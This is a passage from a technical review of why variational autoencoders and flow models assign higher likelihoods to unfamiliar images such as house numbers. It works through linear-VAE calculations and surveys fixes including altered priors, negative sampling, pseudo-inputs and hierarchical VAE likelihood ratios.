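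Nalisnick and colleagues call the expansion "crude". It describes the log-likelihood near the average image, a featureless blur far from real images. The means of SVHN and CIFAR-10 are also not quite equal, differing by up to 38 brightness levels out of 255. At the pixel where they differ most, this adds about 0.022 to the average squared distance from the centre, twice the average difference in variance between the datasets (0.011 per pixel value).

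The assumption of diagonal covariance probably matters most. It ignores relations between neighbouring pixels, so the formula gives the same result for a set of smooth images and a set of speckled ones if each pixel has the same variance in both. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026), adding random noise to SVHN images reversed Glow's ranking of SVHN and CIFAR-10. The noise had a standard deviation of less than two brightness levels, so a person would hardly notice it. It raised SVHN's pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still far below CIFAR-10's value of about 0.062. Pixel variance alone therefore can't explain why SVHN ranked higher without the noise.

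### A linear VAE, where the calculation is exact

A simpler model helps to separate the amount of variation from its direction. In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) studied a VAE whose decoder only multiplies the code by a matrix $W$ and adds a mean $\mu$, with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on every output. This is the same model as probabilistic principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method that finds the directions in which data vary most. The distribution over $x$ is then normal, with covariance $C = WW^\top + \sigma^2 I$, and

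$$\log p(x) = -\frac{1}{2}\left[(x-\mu)^\top C^{-1}(x-\mu) + \log|C| + n\log 2\pi\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of values in $x$. This function is quadratic, with curvature $-C^{-1}$ everywhere, so the second-order formula is exact. Lucas and colleagues also proved that the ELBO of the best linear VAE equals its log-likelihood, which rules out a loose bound as a cause of any inversion.

With the best values of $W$ and $\sigma^2$, a model with $k$ latent coordinates captures the $k$ directions with the largest variance, and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the rest. Suppose each image consists of two independent numbers with variances 4 and 1, and the code has one coordinate. The code captures the first direction, and $\sigma^2$ is 1. The decoder contributes a variance of 3 in the first direction, so the model's covariance is $C = \mathrm{diag}(3+1,\,1) = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$, which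 equals the data's covariance.

Now take outliers with the same mean and variances of 2 and 0.5. Their average lead over the inliers is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{4-2}{4} + \frac{1-0.5}{1}\right] = 0.5 \text{ nats}$$

If the datasets swap roles, the model learns $C = \mathrm{diag}(2, 0.5)$ and the lead becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{2-4}{2} + \frac{0.5-1}{0.5}\right] = -1 \text{ nat}$$

The narrower dataset scores higher in both cases. If the data are normally distributed, the AUROC is 1/3 in the first direction and 2/3 in the second. The two add up to 1 because the second covariance matrix is half the first, so both models rank any two points in the same order. For the Gaussian VAEs of Yong and colleagues, the AUROCs on CIFAR-10 and SVHN also added up to nearly 1 (1.02).

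The result is different for outliers with variances of 0.5 and 3. Their total variance is 3.5, less than the inliers' 5, so a comparison of total variance would predict another inversion. Instead, they score 0.56 nats lower than the inliers:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{4-0.5}{4} + \frac{1-3}{1}\right] = -0.56 \text{ nats}$$

Each unit of variance lowers the average log-likelihood by 0.125 nats in the first direction and 0.5 in the second, because the training data vary less in the second. These outliers have most of their variance in the second direction. A model trained on the outliers gives the original data an average log-likelihood 3.17 nats lower than it gives the outliers, so each model now gives the higher average to its own dataset.

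Variance therefore has to be compared direction by direction, with the most weight on directions in which the training data vary little. *MaRS* (2026) found a similar pattern in medical images. It analysed residuals, the part of the data that a model fails to account for, using the MIDOG collection as the familiar data and the FNAC2019 collection as the outliers. Fewer than a third of the directions held over 90% of the familiar data's residual variance. Relative to the familiar variation, the outliers' deviations were 1.64 times larger in the remaining, low-variance directions.

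### From half a nat to near-total inversion

The outlier's average lead of 0.5 nats is small, and in the two-number example an inlier still scores higher than an outlier a third of the time. But images have many more values. Suppose each image consists of many independent copies of the two-number example. The average lead then grows in proportion to the number of copies, while the random spread of the difference between two images' scores grows only with the square root of that number.

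| Copies | Average lead of outliers (nats) | Spread of the difference (standard deviation) | AUROC | AUROC after swapping the datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 35 | practically 0 | practically 1 |

With 1,000 copies, the average lead is 14 times the standard deviation, so an inlier almost never scores higher. After the swap, a weak advantage adds up in the same way and makes detection almost perfect.

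Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, observed the same trend in real images. They converted images into approximately independent components, kept between 30 and 1,024 of them, and trained RealNVP, a flow-based model, on those they kept. The table gives its AUROCs.

| Training set → outliers | 30 components | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
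|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.314 | 0.298 | 0.292 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 0.349 | 0.204 | 0.116 | 0.084 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.471 | 0.275 | 0.178 | 0.121 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.852 | 0.949 | 0.984 | 0.992 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-100 | 0.862 | 0.914 | 0.954 | 0.993 |
| SVHN → CelebA | 0.948 | 0.972 | 0.981 | 0.998 |

As the number of components increased, the inversion grew stronger when SVHN was the outlier dataset, and detection improved when SVHN was the training set. The change is much slower than in the linear example, at least partly because the gap can differ between components. Raw pixels are also far from independent. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that CIFAR-10 images vary along only 11 to 26 dimensions and SVHN images along 7 to 19, although each image has 3,072 pixel values.

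Their theorem supports the same conclusion as the copies. Under a condition on the two distributions' entropies, which a later section discusses, a lower bound on the inliers' lead falls linearly with the number of dimensions. A second version allows dependence within blocks of values as long as the blocks are independent of each other. The theory also fits their results on 47 tabular datasets, most of which have fewer than 100 columns. A flow's likelihood had an AUROC below 0.5 on only one of them. They think weaker correlations between columns also contribute, so dimension may not be the only reason.

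### What the noise variance does

In the example so far, the model learned the best noise variance. Many VAEs use a fixed one instead, and Mattei and Frellsen suggest that one reason may be that the variance is hard to learn. According to Lucas and colleagues, a linear VAE with a fixed $\sigma^2$ uses a latent coordinate for a direction only if the data's variance in that direction is greater than $\sigma^2$. Otherwise it is better to treat the variation as noise. The encoder then outputs the prior for that coordinate for every image, a failure called posterior collapse.

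The next table shows how this affects detection in the linear example, where the model has one latent coordinate and trains on data with variances of 4 and 1. Positive numbers mean that outliers score higher.

| Fixed $\sigma^2$ | Model covariance | Lead of outliers with variances 2 and 0.5 | Lead of outliers with variances 0.5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | diag(5, 5) | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1 | diag(4, 1) | 0.50 | −0.56 |
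| 0.01 | diag(4, 0.01) | 25.25 | −99.56 |

At $\sigma^2 = 5$, both directions have less variance than the noise, so the model does not use its latent code. All directions then count equally and only total variance matters, so the outliers with variances 0.5 and 3 now score higher than the inliers. At $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, a squared deviation in the second direction, which the code can't represent, lowers the score 400 times as much as the same deviation in the first. The score then measures almost only reconstruction error, which makes both the successful detection and the inversion far more extreme.

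Deep VAEs show a similar dependence on $\sigma^2$. Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200 latent coordinates on MNIST, five times for each setting. They counted a coordinate as collapsed if its KL divergence from the prior was below 0.01 for at least 99% of the training images.

| Fixed $\sigma^2$ | Collapsed coordinates | KL term (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 29 |
| 1 | 27% | 125 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 369 |
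| 0.01 | 0% | 696 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 756 |

They had transformed the pixel values first, so these variances are not on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 1. Learning the variance helped less than the linear theory predicts. The learned variance ended between 1.18 and 1.32 from every starting value, but the share of collapsed coordinates still ranged from 23% to 74%. The pattern was less regular in their VAEs trained on CelebA faces, where 3% of coordinates collapsed at a fixed variance of 1 and 33% at 0.1.

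These experiments did not test outlier detection, but they suggest that two Gaussian VAEs with different variances could rank the same datasets differently. The stated variance also isn't always the effective one. Yong and colleagues fixed the variance at 1, but they also tried weights from 0.001 to 10 for a regularisation term, presumably the KL term for the VAE. A small weight would act like a small variance, which would explain why their VAE trained on CIFAR-10 could reproduce so much detail.

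### Smooth images leave less detail behind

For a linear VAE, the distance term in the log-likelihood splits into two parts. One is the squared error left over after projecting the image onto the directions the code captures, divided by $\sigma^2$. The other measures how unusual the image is within those directions. *One Subspace Is Not Enough* (2026) used a mixture of probabilistic PCA models to test how much each part contributes to detecting anomalies in image patches. The leftover error alone detected anomalies about as well as the full density. Detection collapsed when each component of the mixture estimated its own noise variance.

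In a deep Gaussian VAE, the leftover error is whatever the decoder fails to reproduce. A short code has room for broad features such as background colour and large shapes, but not for all the fine texture of fur or leaves. House numbers are often blurry and contain few colours, so little error remains once the code captures their broad features. The model can therefore reproduce them with smaller errors than the photographs in its own training set. This explanation is an inference from the linear model, but the reconstructions in several studies support it. Xiao and colleagues observed that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 reconstructs images from several other datasets very well, and *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) also shows high-quality reconstructions of house numbers.

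Yong and colleagues attribute their result to the network copying its input, which explains why the error on house numbers is small but not why the error on photographs is larger. A network that copied every image perfectly would have no error on either dataset and an AUROC of 0.5, but their Gaussian VAE had an AUROC of 0.045. The difference comes from detail that the network fails to copy, which photographs have more of.

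Lu and colleagues found that smoother images get higher densities within a single dataset. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by the densities from several kinds of network, not including VAEs. Images with plain backgrounds ranked highest and busy, textured ones lowest. The researchers also compared these rankings with the size of each image as a JPEG file, since simpler images compress better. The rank correlation (1 for identical rankings) was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT, which predicts an image pixel by pixel. The ranking from DINOv2, a network trained to produce image features, barely agreed with those from most of the other models. Lu and colleagues think this is because DINOv2 was trained on much larger images.

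The preference for simpler images hardly depended on the training data. Lu and colleagues retrained iGPT on a single image, the one the original models had given the lowest density. Its ranking of the test images still correlated at about 0.95 with the fully trained model's. For Glow, the correlation was between 0.84 and 0.89. An abundance of simple images in the training set therefore can't be the main cause, and they don't claim to know what is.

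The linear model suggests why their faint noise affected Glow so much. Random noise spreads equally over all directions, including those in which natural images hardly vary. If the model's variance in a direction is $\lambda$, noise with variance 0.00004 lowers the log-likelihood by an average of $0.00004/(2\lambda)$ nats in that direction. The total over 3,072 pixel values is about 600 nats if $\lambda$ is 0.0001 everywhere, but only 6 nats if it is 0.01. The second-order formula is therefore consistent with the result if it uses full covariance matrices instead of pixel variances. By the same calculation, a Gaussian VAE with $\sigma = 0.1$ should be much less sensitive to this noise than Glow, because its variance can't fall below 0.01 in any direction. Lu and colleagues did not test this prediction.

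Contrast has a less consistent effect than smoothness. Greying images, which lowers their contrast, raised their likelihood under Glow. The categorical VAE of Chauhan and colleagues also gave higher likelihoods to low-contrast images, but their continuous Bernoulli VAE gave higher likelihoods to high-contrast ones. When trained on celebrity faces, the continuous Bernoulli VAE gave its highest likelihoods to faces that stood out sharply against a dark background, and it also gave high likelihoods to photographs of German traffic signs. So low contrast raises an image's likelihood only if the noise model doesn't reward extreme pixel values more than it penalises the extra error.

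### Better reconstruction can mean worse detection

If reconstruction error identifies outliers, a VAE that reproduces more detail may become a worse detector. In the linear example with $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ and one latent coordinate, outliers with variances of 0.5 and 3 have an average reconstruction penalty of about 150 nats, compared with 50 for the inliers. A second latent coordinate lets the model reproduce both directions almost perfectly. The penalties fall to about 0.015 nats for the outliers and 0.006 for the inliers, so reconstruction error barely distinguishes the two groups. The outliers' full log-likelihood is still 0.56 nats lower, but almost all of that difference now comes from the KL term.

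*Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture* (2022) describes the same change in nonlinear autoencoders trained on MNIST. It compares 19 autoencoders on ten datasets. Networks with few latent dimensions turned every input into something like an MNIST character, while those with enough dimensions could reconstruct an unfamiliar image as something other than a digit.

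In *Mitigating the Reconstruction-Detection Trade-off in VAE-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Senellart, Solal and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off in brain scans. They trained VAEs on healthy people's scans, which show how much glucose each part of the brain uses. They then altered other healthy scans to simulate the reduced activity typical of Alzheimer's disease, so they knew exactly which parts were abnormal. They counted a part of a scan as suspicious if it differed strongly from its reconstruction.

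They used Gaussian noise with variance 1 and tested 12 combinations of $\beta$ (the weight of the KL term) and code length, with four values of $\beta$ and codes of 20, 64 or 256 numbers. Models with longer codes and smaller $\beta$ reconstructed healthy scans better but detected the simulated disease worse. The next table shows their results for codes of 64 numbers. Average precision measures how well the suspicious areas match the simulated damage, and a perfect score is 100.

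| Model | Error on healthy scans (mean squared error × 1,000) | Average precision, milder disease | Average precision, more severe disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 1.14 | 48 | 79 |
| $\beta = 10$ | 1.18 | 51 | 81 |
| $\beta = 30$ | 1.24 | 53 | 80 |
| $\beta = 50$ | 1.26 | 56 | 82 |
| Sparse VAE | 1.20 | 56 | 85 |

The effect is clearest for mild disease. For severe disease, the differences between values of $\beta$ are about as large as the variation between training runs. The sparse VAE, which adds noise to latent coordinates unless they are useful for reconstruction, is an exception to the trade-off. It had a lower error than the VAE with $\beta = 50$ and detected the damage at least as well. On scans of 50 healthy people and 50 real patients, every model had an AUROC of about 0.81, with no significant differences.

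These anomalies are small changes in a familiar image, and the decoder should ideally replace them with healthy tissue. SVHN is harder because the whole image is unfamiliar and may contain less detail than the training images. Restricting the code of a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 would increase the error on house numbers, but probably on photographs too. This may be why sparsity and regularisation did not help Yong and colleagues.

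### Why clothes and digits behave differently

In the linear example, the outliers with variances of 2 and 0.5 vary less than the inliers in every direction, whereas those with variances of 0.5 and 3 vary less overall but more in the direction that the code misses. SVHN under Gaussian noise behaves like the first group, and the digits behave like the second. A digit has fewer grey tones than a shirt, but its thin, curved strokes lie where a shirt has no edges, so a code that has learned the outlines of clothes can't easily represent them. When Yong and colleagues gave digits to a VAE trained on clothes, its reconstructions resembled clothes, which leaves a large squared error wherever the strokes should be.

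In the other direction, a VAE trained on digits has learned strokes and can't easily fill in the broad grey area of a coat. Each network is therefore better at reproducing its own kind of image, which fits the AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.999. A VAE trained on CIFAR-10 must represent a much wider range of colours and shapes, and the broad patterns it learns from photographs may reproduce a house number equally well.

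This account of the grey datasets is an inference. None of these studies broke down the errors by direction, and some reconstructions don't fit it. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST reproduced digits in high quality, as did the categorical VAEs of Xiao and colleagues. Some networks trained on clothes can therefore reproduce digits, and code length is one likely reason that others can't.

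The degree of compression doesn't explain the whole contrast between grey and colour images. Csiszárik and colleagues used one latent number for every 78 pixel values in grey images and one for every 31 in colour images, so their grey networks had far less capacity to reproduce unfamiliar detail. But the ratios in Yong's study were similar, at 39 for clothes and 31 for CIFAR-10, and the Gaussian results were still at opposite extremes. The content of the images must therefore matter too, unless other differences between the networks account for the results.

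Results from flow-based models indirectly support the role of the code. A flow reproduces every image exactly, so digits have no reconstruction error and should keep any advantage they gain from being simple. Glow, which is a flow, does rank digits above clothes. The inversion in the Bernoulli VAEs of Csiszárik and colleagues also became stronger when the code grew from 10 to 50 numbers.

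## Does the latent code recognise outliers, and can it be trained to?

The reconstruction term can't flag an unfamiliar image that the decoder reproduces well. But the encoder might still give the image a latent code far from the prior, which would make the KL term large. Csiszárik and colleagues tested this on the VAEs whose ELBO results appear above, ranking images by the KL term alone. The KL term detected outliers poorly under every noise model, so they changed the training to improve detection. Other groups have changed the prior, the decoder's variance or the number of latent layers.

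### The KL term on its own

In the table, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the inlier has the smaller KL term.

| Training set → outliers | Bernoulli | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Fashion-MNIST → Letters | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| MNIST → Fashion-MNIST | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| MNIST → Letters | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Letters → Fashion-MNIST | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Letters → MNIST | 0.37 | 0.36 |
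| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

For VAEs trained on CIFAR-10, the noise model has little effect on which images lie closer to the prior. With Gaussian noise, the house number lies closer than the photograph in 75% of pairs, and quantized Gaussian noise gives a similar result, with an AUROC of 0.28. The training set also has little effect under Gaussian noise, as the house number is closer in 74% of pairs when the VAE trains on house numbers instead. Clothes and digits behave the same way under Gaussian noise, with the digit closer in 74% of pairs when the VAE trains on clothes and in 71% when it trains on digits.

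The ELBO of the Gaussian VAE trained on clothes detects digits with an AUROC of 0.98. Its KL term gives the digits better scores than the clothes, so this success must come entirely from the reconstruction term, which outweighs the KL term. In the Bernoulli VAE trained on SVHN, the KL term alone detects CIFAR-10 fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.87, but the full ELBO, which adds the reconstruction term, does no better than chance.

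The KL term has little influence on the ELBO partly because it is small. In the Bernoulli VAE trained on clothes, it averages 15.6 nats per test image, out of a total score of about 239. When Csiszárik and colleagues raised the code length from 10 to 500 numbers, the average for clothes never exceeded about 18 nats, which suggests that the network leaves most of the extra coordinates unused. The AUROC of the KL term varied between 0.42 and 0.76 with no clear trend.

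### Why outliers land near the prior

Training rewards the encoder for mapping every training image close to the prior, and it includes no images that should be mapped elsewhere. Csiszárik and colleagues argue that we should therefore expect the encoder to map unfamiliar images close to the prior too.

The linear VAE from the previous section makes this concrete. Its training images consist of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with variances 4 and 1. It has one latent coordinate and a noise variance of 1. The best encoder gives each image a normal distribution with mean $\sqrt{3}\,x_1/4$ and variance 1/4, so the KL term is

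$$\mathrm{KL}(x) = 0.094\,x_1^2 + 0.318$$

The code doesn't represent the second number, $x_2$, so the KL term stays the same however strange $x_2$ is. The table gives average penalties in nats, omitting a constant that is the same for all images.

| Variances of the images | Reconstruction penalty | KL term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 (inliers) | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.69 |
| 2 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 1.19 |
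| 0.5 and 3 | 1.89 | 0.37 | 2.26 |

The outliers with variances of 0.5 and 3 have the smallest KL term, although the ELBO correctly gives them the lowest score. The same happens with digits under a Gaussian VAE trained on clothes. The KL term is large when an image has an unusual amount of something the code represents, such as a very bright or very large shirt, but a short code leaves out much of what makes an outlier unfamiliar.

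### Local and global evaluation

Butepage and colleagues argue that, apart from the noise model's effect, likelihood estimates are biased upwards when researchers replace the global prior with the encoder's local distribution, which favours the few codes that suit the image.

Suppose an unfamiliar image has a probability of 0.5 under one rare code and practically zero under all others, and that the prior gives the rare code a probability of 0.001. Averaged over the prior, the image's probability is 0.0005, a log-likelihood of −7.6. If the encoder puts all its weight on the rare code, the reconstruction term is only −0.69. The KL term subtracts 6.91 nats because the code is so improbable under the prior, so the ELBO is also −7.6.

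A score that omits the KL term, such as Yong and colleagues', has no such penalty, so the argument applies fully to it. The argument applies less to the ELBO, where local evaluation can distort the ranking only if the bound is looser for familiar images. Xiao and colleagues' importance-weighted results already made that explanation unlikely for categorical VAEs.

### Changing the prior

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, argue that a prior with a single peak, such as the standard normal, suits many datasets badly. Fashion-MNIST, for example, contains distinct clusters such as shoes, shirts and bags. A continuous, invertible mapping cannot split one connected region into separate pieces, so a model that maps a single peak onto several clusters leaves connecting regions of fairly high density between them, where outliers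 can fall.

They showed this with a small flow-based model trained on two clusters of points in a plane. With a single-peaked prior, the average log-likelihood was −3.25 for the training distribution and −4.87 for outliers in the empty space between the clusters. With a two-peaked prior, the outliers' average fell to −40.11.

They then trained VAEs on two classes from Fashion-MNIST, trousers and sneakers. The two-peaked prior was centred at +75 and −75 on the first latent coordinate, with a variance of 1 around each centre. They assigned each class to its own peak before training, so the KL term pulled trousers towards one centre and sneakers towards the other. At test time, they scored images under the whole mixture, without labels. The table shows how the VAEs scored MNIST digits.

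| Prior | Training images | Average negative log-likelihood of digits |
|---|---|---|
| One peak | Trousers and sneakers | 1,648 |
| One peak | Trousers only | 1,977 |
| One peak | Sneakers only | 1,578 |
| Two peaks | Trousers and sneakers | 2,822 |

The second prior lowered the digits' log-likelihood by 1,174 nats, and the clothes now scored higher than the digits. The two VAEs trained on one class each still gave digits far higher likelihoods than the two-peaked model did, so this change did not happen only because each peak covers simpler data. Separating the classes seems to push digits into the empty space between the peaks. If the prior accounted for the whole 1,174-nat drop, the digits would typically lie at a distance of about 48 from the nearest centre, because the penalty is half the squared distance.

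The method makes the latent part of the score large enough to compete with the reconstruction term, but it needs well-separated clusters. Kamoi and Kobayashi used small subsets of the data because complete datasets would have required many peaks. They split each of two CIFAR-10 classes into four clusters and trained on one cluster from each, because the images within a whole class were still too diverse. With this reduced training set, the two-peaked prior lowered the VAE's likelihoods for house numbers. Kamoi and Kobayashi conclude that the method is difficult to apply to complex datasets, even when the classes are known in advance.

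### Negative sampling

Csiszárik and colleagues instead train the encoder to send unfamiliar images to a different place. They keep the standard normal prior for training images and add a second one, the negative prior $\bar{p}(z)$, which is a standard normal distribution with a shifted centre. Each training step uses ordinary images $x$ and negative samples $\bar{x}$, which stand in for outliers. The loss is

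$$-\text{ELBO}(x) + \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|\bar{x})\,\|\,\bar{p}(z)\right)$$

The first part trains the VAE as usual. The second pulls the codes of negative samples towards the negative prior. The decoder does not learn to reconstruct images from codes near that prior, so an outlier encoded there should have a large KL term and a poor reconstruction. Scoring uses only the ordinary ELBO or KL term, so the user needs negative samples only during training.

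The negative prior is far from the ordinary prior. For grey images, it is centred at 8 on each of 10 coordinates, which gives a KL divergence of 320 nats between the two. For colour images, it is centred at 25 on each of 100 coordinates, and the divergence is 31,250 nats. If the encoder maps an image to the negative prior, the image's KL term is far larger than any ordinary difference in reconstruction.

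Negative samples can come from an auxiliary dataset. In the greyscale experiments, the researchers used whichever of Fashion-MNIST, MNIST and EMNIST-Letters was neither the inlier nor the outlier dataset. In the colour experiments, they used small ImageNet photographs.

The adversarial version needs no second dataset because it uses the VAE's own generated images as negatives. The decoder produces these images from codes drawn from the ordinary prior. The encoder learns to map them to the negative prior, while the decoder learns to produce images that the encoder will map near the ordinary prior. If the decoder became perfect, the encoder's task would make no sense, because generated images would be indistinguishable from real ones. Csiszárik and colleagues reply that decoders are imperfect in practice, and that imperfect images may still help train the encoder.

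The next table gives AUROCs for the full ELBO.

| Training set → outliers | Noise model | No negatives | Auxiliary negatives | Adversarial negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | Bernoulli | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| | Gaussian | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Letters → Fashion-MNIST | Bernoulli | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| | Gaussian | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Letters → MNIST | Bernoulli | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
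| | Gaussian | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | Bernoulli | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| | Gaussian | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| | Quantized Gaussian | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

Auxiliary negatives almost remove the effect of the noise model on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The AUROCs based on the KL term alone are identical to those in the table for this pair, so the latent code now determines the ranking. A separate experiment with Bernoulli noise supports this. The researchers trained the VAE on clothes, with letters as negatives that it also learned to reconstruct. It could then reconstruct digits, but the ELBO still separated digits from clothes with an AUROC of 0.99. The KL term averaged 16 nats for clothes and 322 for digits.

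Adversarial negatives help most where the ordinary VAE fails, but they can damage a detector that already works. The score of the Gaussian VAE trained on clothes fell from 0.98 to 0.80 against digits and from 0.97 to 0.85 against letters, most likely because the enlarged KL term now outweighs the reconstruction term in the ELBO. On digits, the KL term improved from 0.26 to 0.74 but was still much worse than the reconstruction term had been. A user who doesn't know what outliers to expect can't tell in advance whether the adversarial version will help or harm.

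It can also make the VAE a worse model of its training data. With Bernoulli noise, the score for test clothes worsened from 0.44 to 0.68 bits per dimension, about 130 nats per image. The average score for digits was around $10^{18}$ bits per dimension, yet the AUROC was only 0.70. A few digits with enormous penalties must account for most of that average, while many others still score better than clothes.

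Csiszárik and colleagues emphasise that adversarial training improved the KL term's AUROC in all six grey directions under both noise models. It didn't help in every colour experiment. For VAEs trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, the KL term's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.70 with Bernoulli noise and stayed at 0.74 with Gaussian noise.

### Do auxiliary images make the test easier?

Training a VAE on clothes with handwritten letters as negatives makes it much easier for the model to detect digits as outliers later. Letters and digits look almost alike, so the encoder only has to learn that handwriting is not clothing. In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) object in general to training on example outliers, because the examples build in assumptions about what outliers look like and may harm detection when the real ones are different.

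Csiszárik and colleagues' results largely support the objection. For detecting digits, negatives of cursive Japanese characters worked as well as letters, with an AUROC of 1.00. The AUROC was only 0.47 when the negatives were random pixels and 0.44 when they were images of clothes with added Gaussian noise. The researchers think these noisy images are too easy to tell apart from real ones, so the encoder learns nothing that would help it recognise digits.

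The failure on letters against digits shows the same dependence. With clothes as negatives, the Bernoulli model's AUROC stayed at 0.58 and the Gaussian model's fell from 0.67 to 0.58. Csiszárik and colleagues say the auxiliary dataset has to "wedge in between" the inliers and the outliers, and skirts and boots don't help distinguish a letter from a digit. Adversarial negatives raised the Bernoulli model's AUROC to 0.73 but did not improve the Gaussian model's.

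The researchers also used the outliers to choose the size of the shift. They tried several values on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the two pairs on which they report the largest improvements.

The CIFAR-10 experiments are more convincing, because ImageNet photographs look more like CIFAR-10 than like house numbers. An encoder trained to separate CIFAR-10 from ImageNet still maps most house numbers away from the ordinary prior. The latent code is therefore probably large enough to distinguish these datasets, but ordinary VAE training does not train the encoder to do so.

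### Pseudo-inputs and a learned decoder variance

A decoder that learns its own variance also needs training on latent codes unlike those produced by the training data. Otherwise, it may predict low variance for them, because neural networks extrapolate unpredictably. *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg, 2022) trains the decoder to predict high variance for these codes. The negative examples are latent codes instead of images, so the method needs no auxiliary dataset.

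They first train the encoder and the decoder's average output until both converge. They then move the codes of training images in small steps towards regions where such codes are rarer. The resulting codes, called pseudo-inputs, lie just outside the familiar region. Finally, they train the decoder's variance to match the actual errors on training images and to return to a chosen high level at the pseudo-inputs. The average output is already fixed at this stage, so this training cannot make it worse.

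Their decoder predicts a distribution over variances instead of a single variance. Averaging over it turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails. The chosen distribution over variances also discourages values close to zero, which reduces the risk of the infinite likelihoods that Mattei and Frellsen described.

High variance outside the familiar region can reveal an outlier even when the decoder reproduces it perfectly. For an ordinary Gaussian, raising the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the log-likelihood of a perfect reconstruction by 1.61 nats per pixel, or about 1,262 nats for a 784-pixel image. This works only if the encoder sends the outlier to that region, and at first it often doesn't. When Segonne and colleagues gave digits to a VAE trained on clothes, the decoder initially produced clothes. After they refitted the encoder to MNIST with the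 decoder fixed, the digits' codes moved out of the familiar region, because the wide distribution outside it penalises a bad match less than the narrow one inside.

After this step, the likelihoods of clothes and digits separated clearly, and Segonne and colleagues report better detection than Havtorn's group had achieved. The method also detected letters and Japanese characters better than an ordinary Gaussian VAE did. But all these tests used VAEs trained on Fashion-MNIST, where Gaussian noise already works well in other studies, so it is unclear whether the method would help a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 detect SVHN images.

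The effect on the model's fit to its own data was mixed. The table compares the model with a VAE using an ordinary Gaussian decoder with learned variances.

| Dataset | Log-likelihood, Gaussian VAE | Log-likelihood, pseudo-input training | Sampling error, Gaussian VAE | Sampling error, pseudo-input training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2,216 | 2,350 | 0.171 | 0.158 |
| SVHN | 4,305 | 4,133 | 0.097 | 0.087 |
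| CIFAR-10 | 2,931 | 2,669 | 0.154 | 0.129 |

The sampling error, which is the root mean squared difference between an image and a sample from its reconstructed distribution, fell on all three datasets, but the log-likelihood improved only on Fashion-MNIST. Segonne and colleagues suspect that using the same target variance for every pixel and colour channel works poorly for colour images. Generating and using the pseudo-inputs added about 26% to the training time.

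### Hierarchical VAEs

A hierarchical VAE has several layers of latent codes, $z_1$ to $z_L$. The model first draws the top code, $z_L$, from the prior, then uses each code to predict a distribution for the one below. It predicts the pixels from the lowest code, $z_1$. Higher codes tend to represent broad properties, such as the type of object, while lower ones add edges and textures.

Havtorn and colleagues argue that the lower layers cause the inversion because their features suit many kinds of image. They trained one model on clothes and another on digits, gave both the same images, and compared their internal features. The features correlated strongly in the early layers and less in the later ones. A model with general-purpose features for edges and textures can reconstruct an unfamiliar image well, so detection depends on the KL term. That term is a sum over all latent coordinates, so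 the lower layers, which usually have many more coordinates, outweigh the higher ones.

Their remedy is to stop the lowest $k$ layers from seeing the image. The encoder supplies only the higher codes, and the model predicts the lower codes from those. The resulting bound is

$$\mathcal{L}^{>k}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x|z)\,p(z_{>k})}{q(z_{>k}|x)}\right]$$

where $z_{>k}$ stands for the codes above layer $k$. This is a compromise between local and global evaluation, since it uses the encoder for the higher layers and the model's own expectations for the lower ones. In a model trained on celebrity faces, a man's sunglasses first turned into ordinary glasses and then disappeared as more layers relied on those expectations. Digits given to a model trained on clothes likewise turned into something more like clothes.

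The bound alone was still a weak detector. Havtorn and colleagues therefore subtract it from the ordinary ELBO, $\mathcal{L}(x)$:

$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}^{>k}(x)$$

A high value means that the model can't predict the image's details from the higher codes and has to get them from the image itself. The term $\log p(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. With Bernoulli noise, so does each pixel's perfect-reconstruction score, because it is the same in both bounds. This removes the advantage that the formula gives to black pixels and leaves only reconstruction errors and latent terms.

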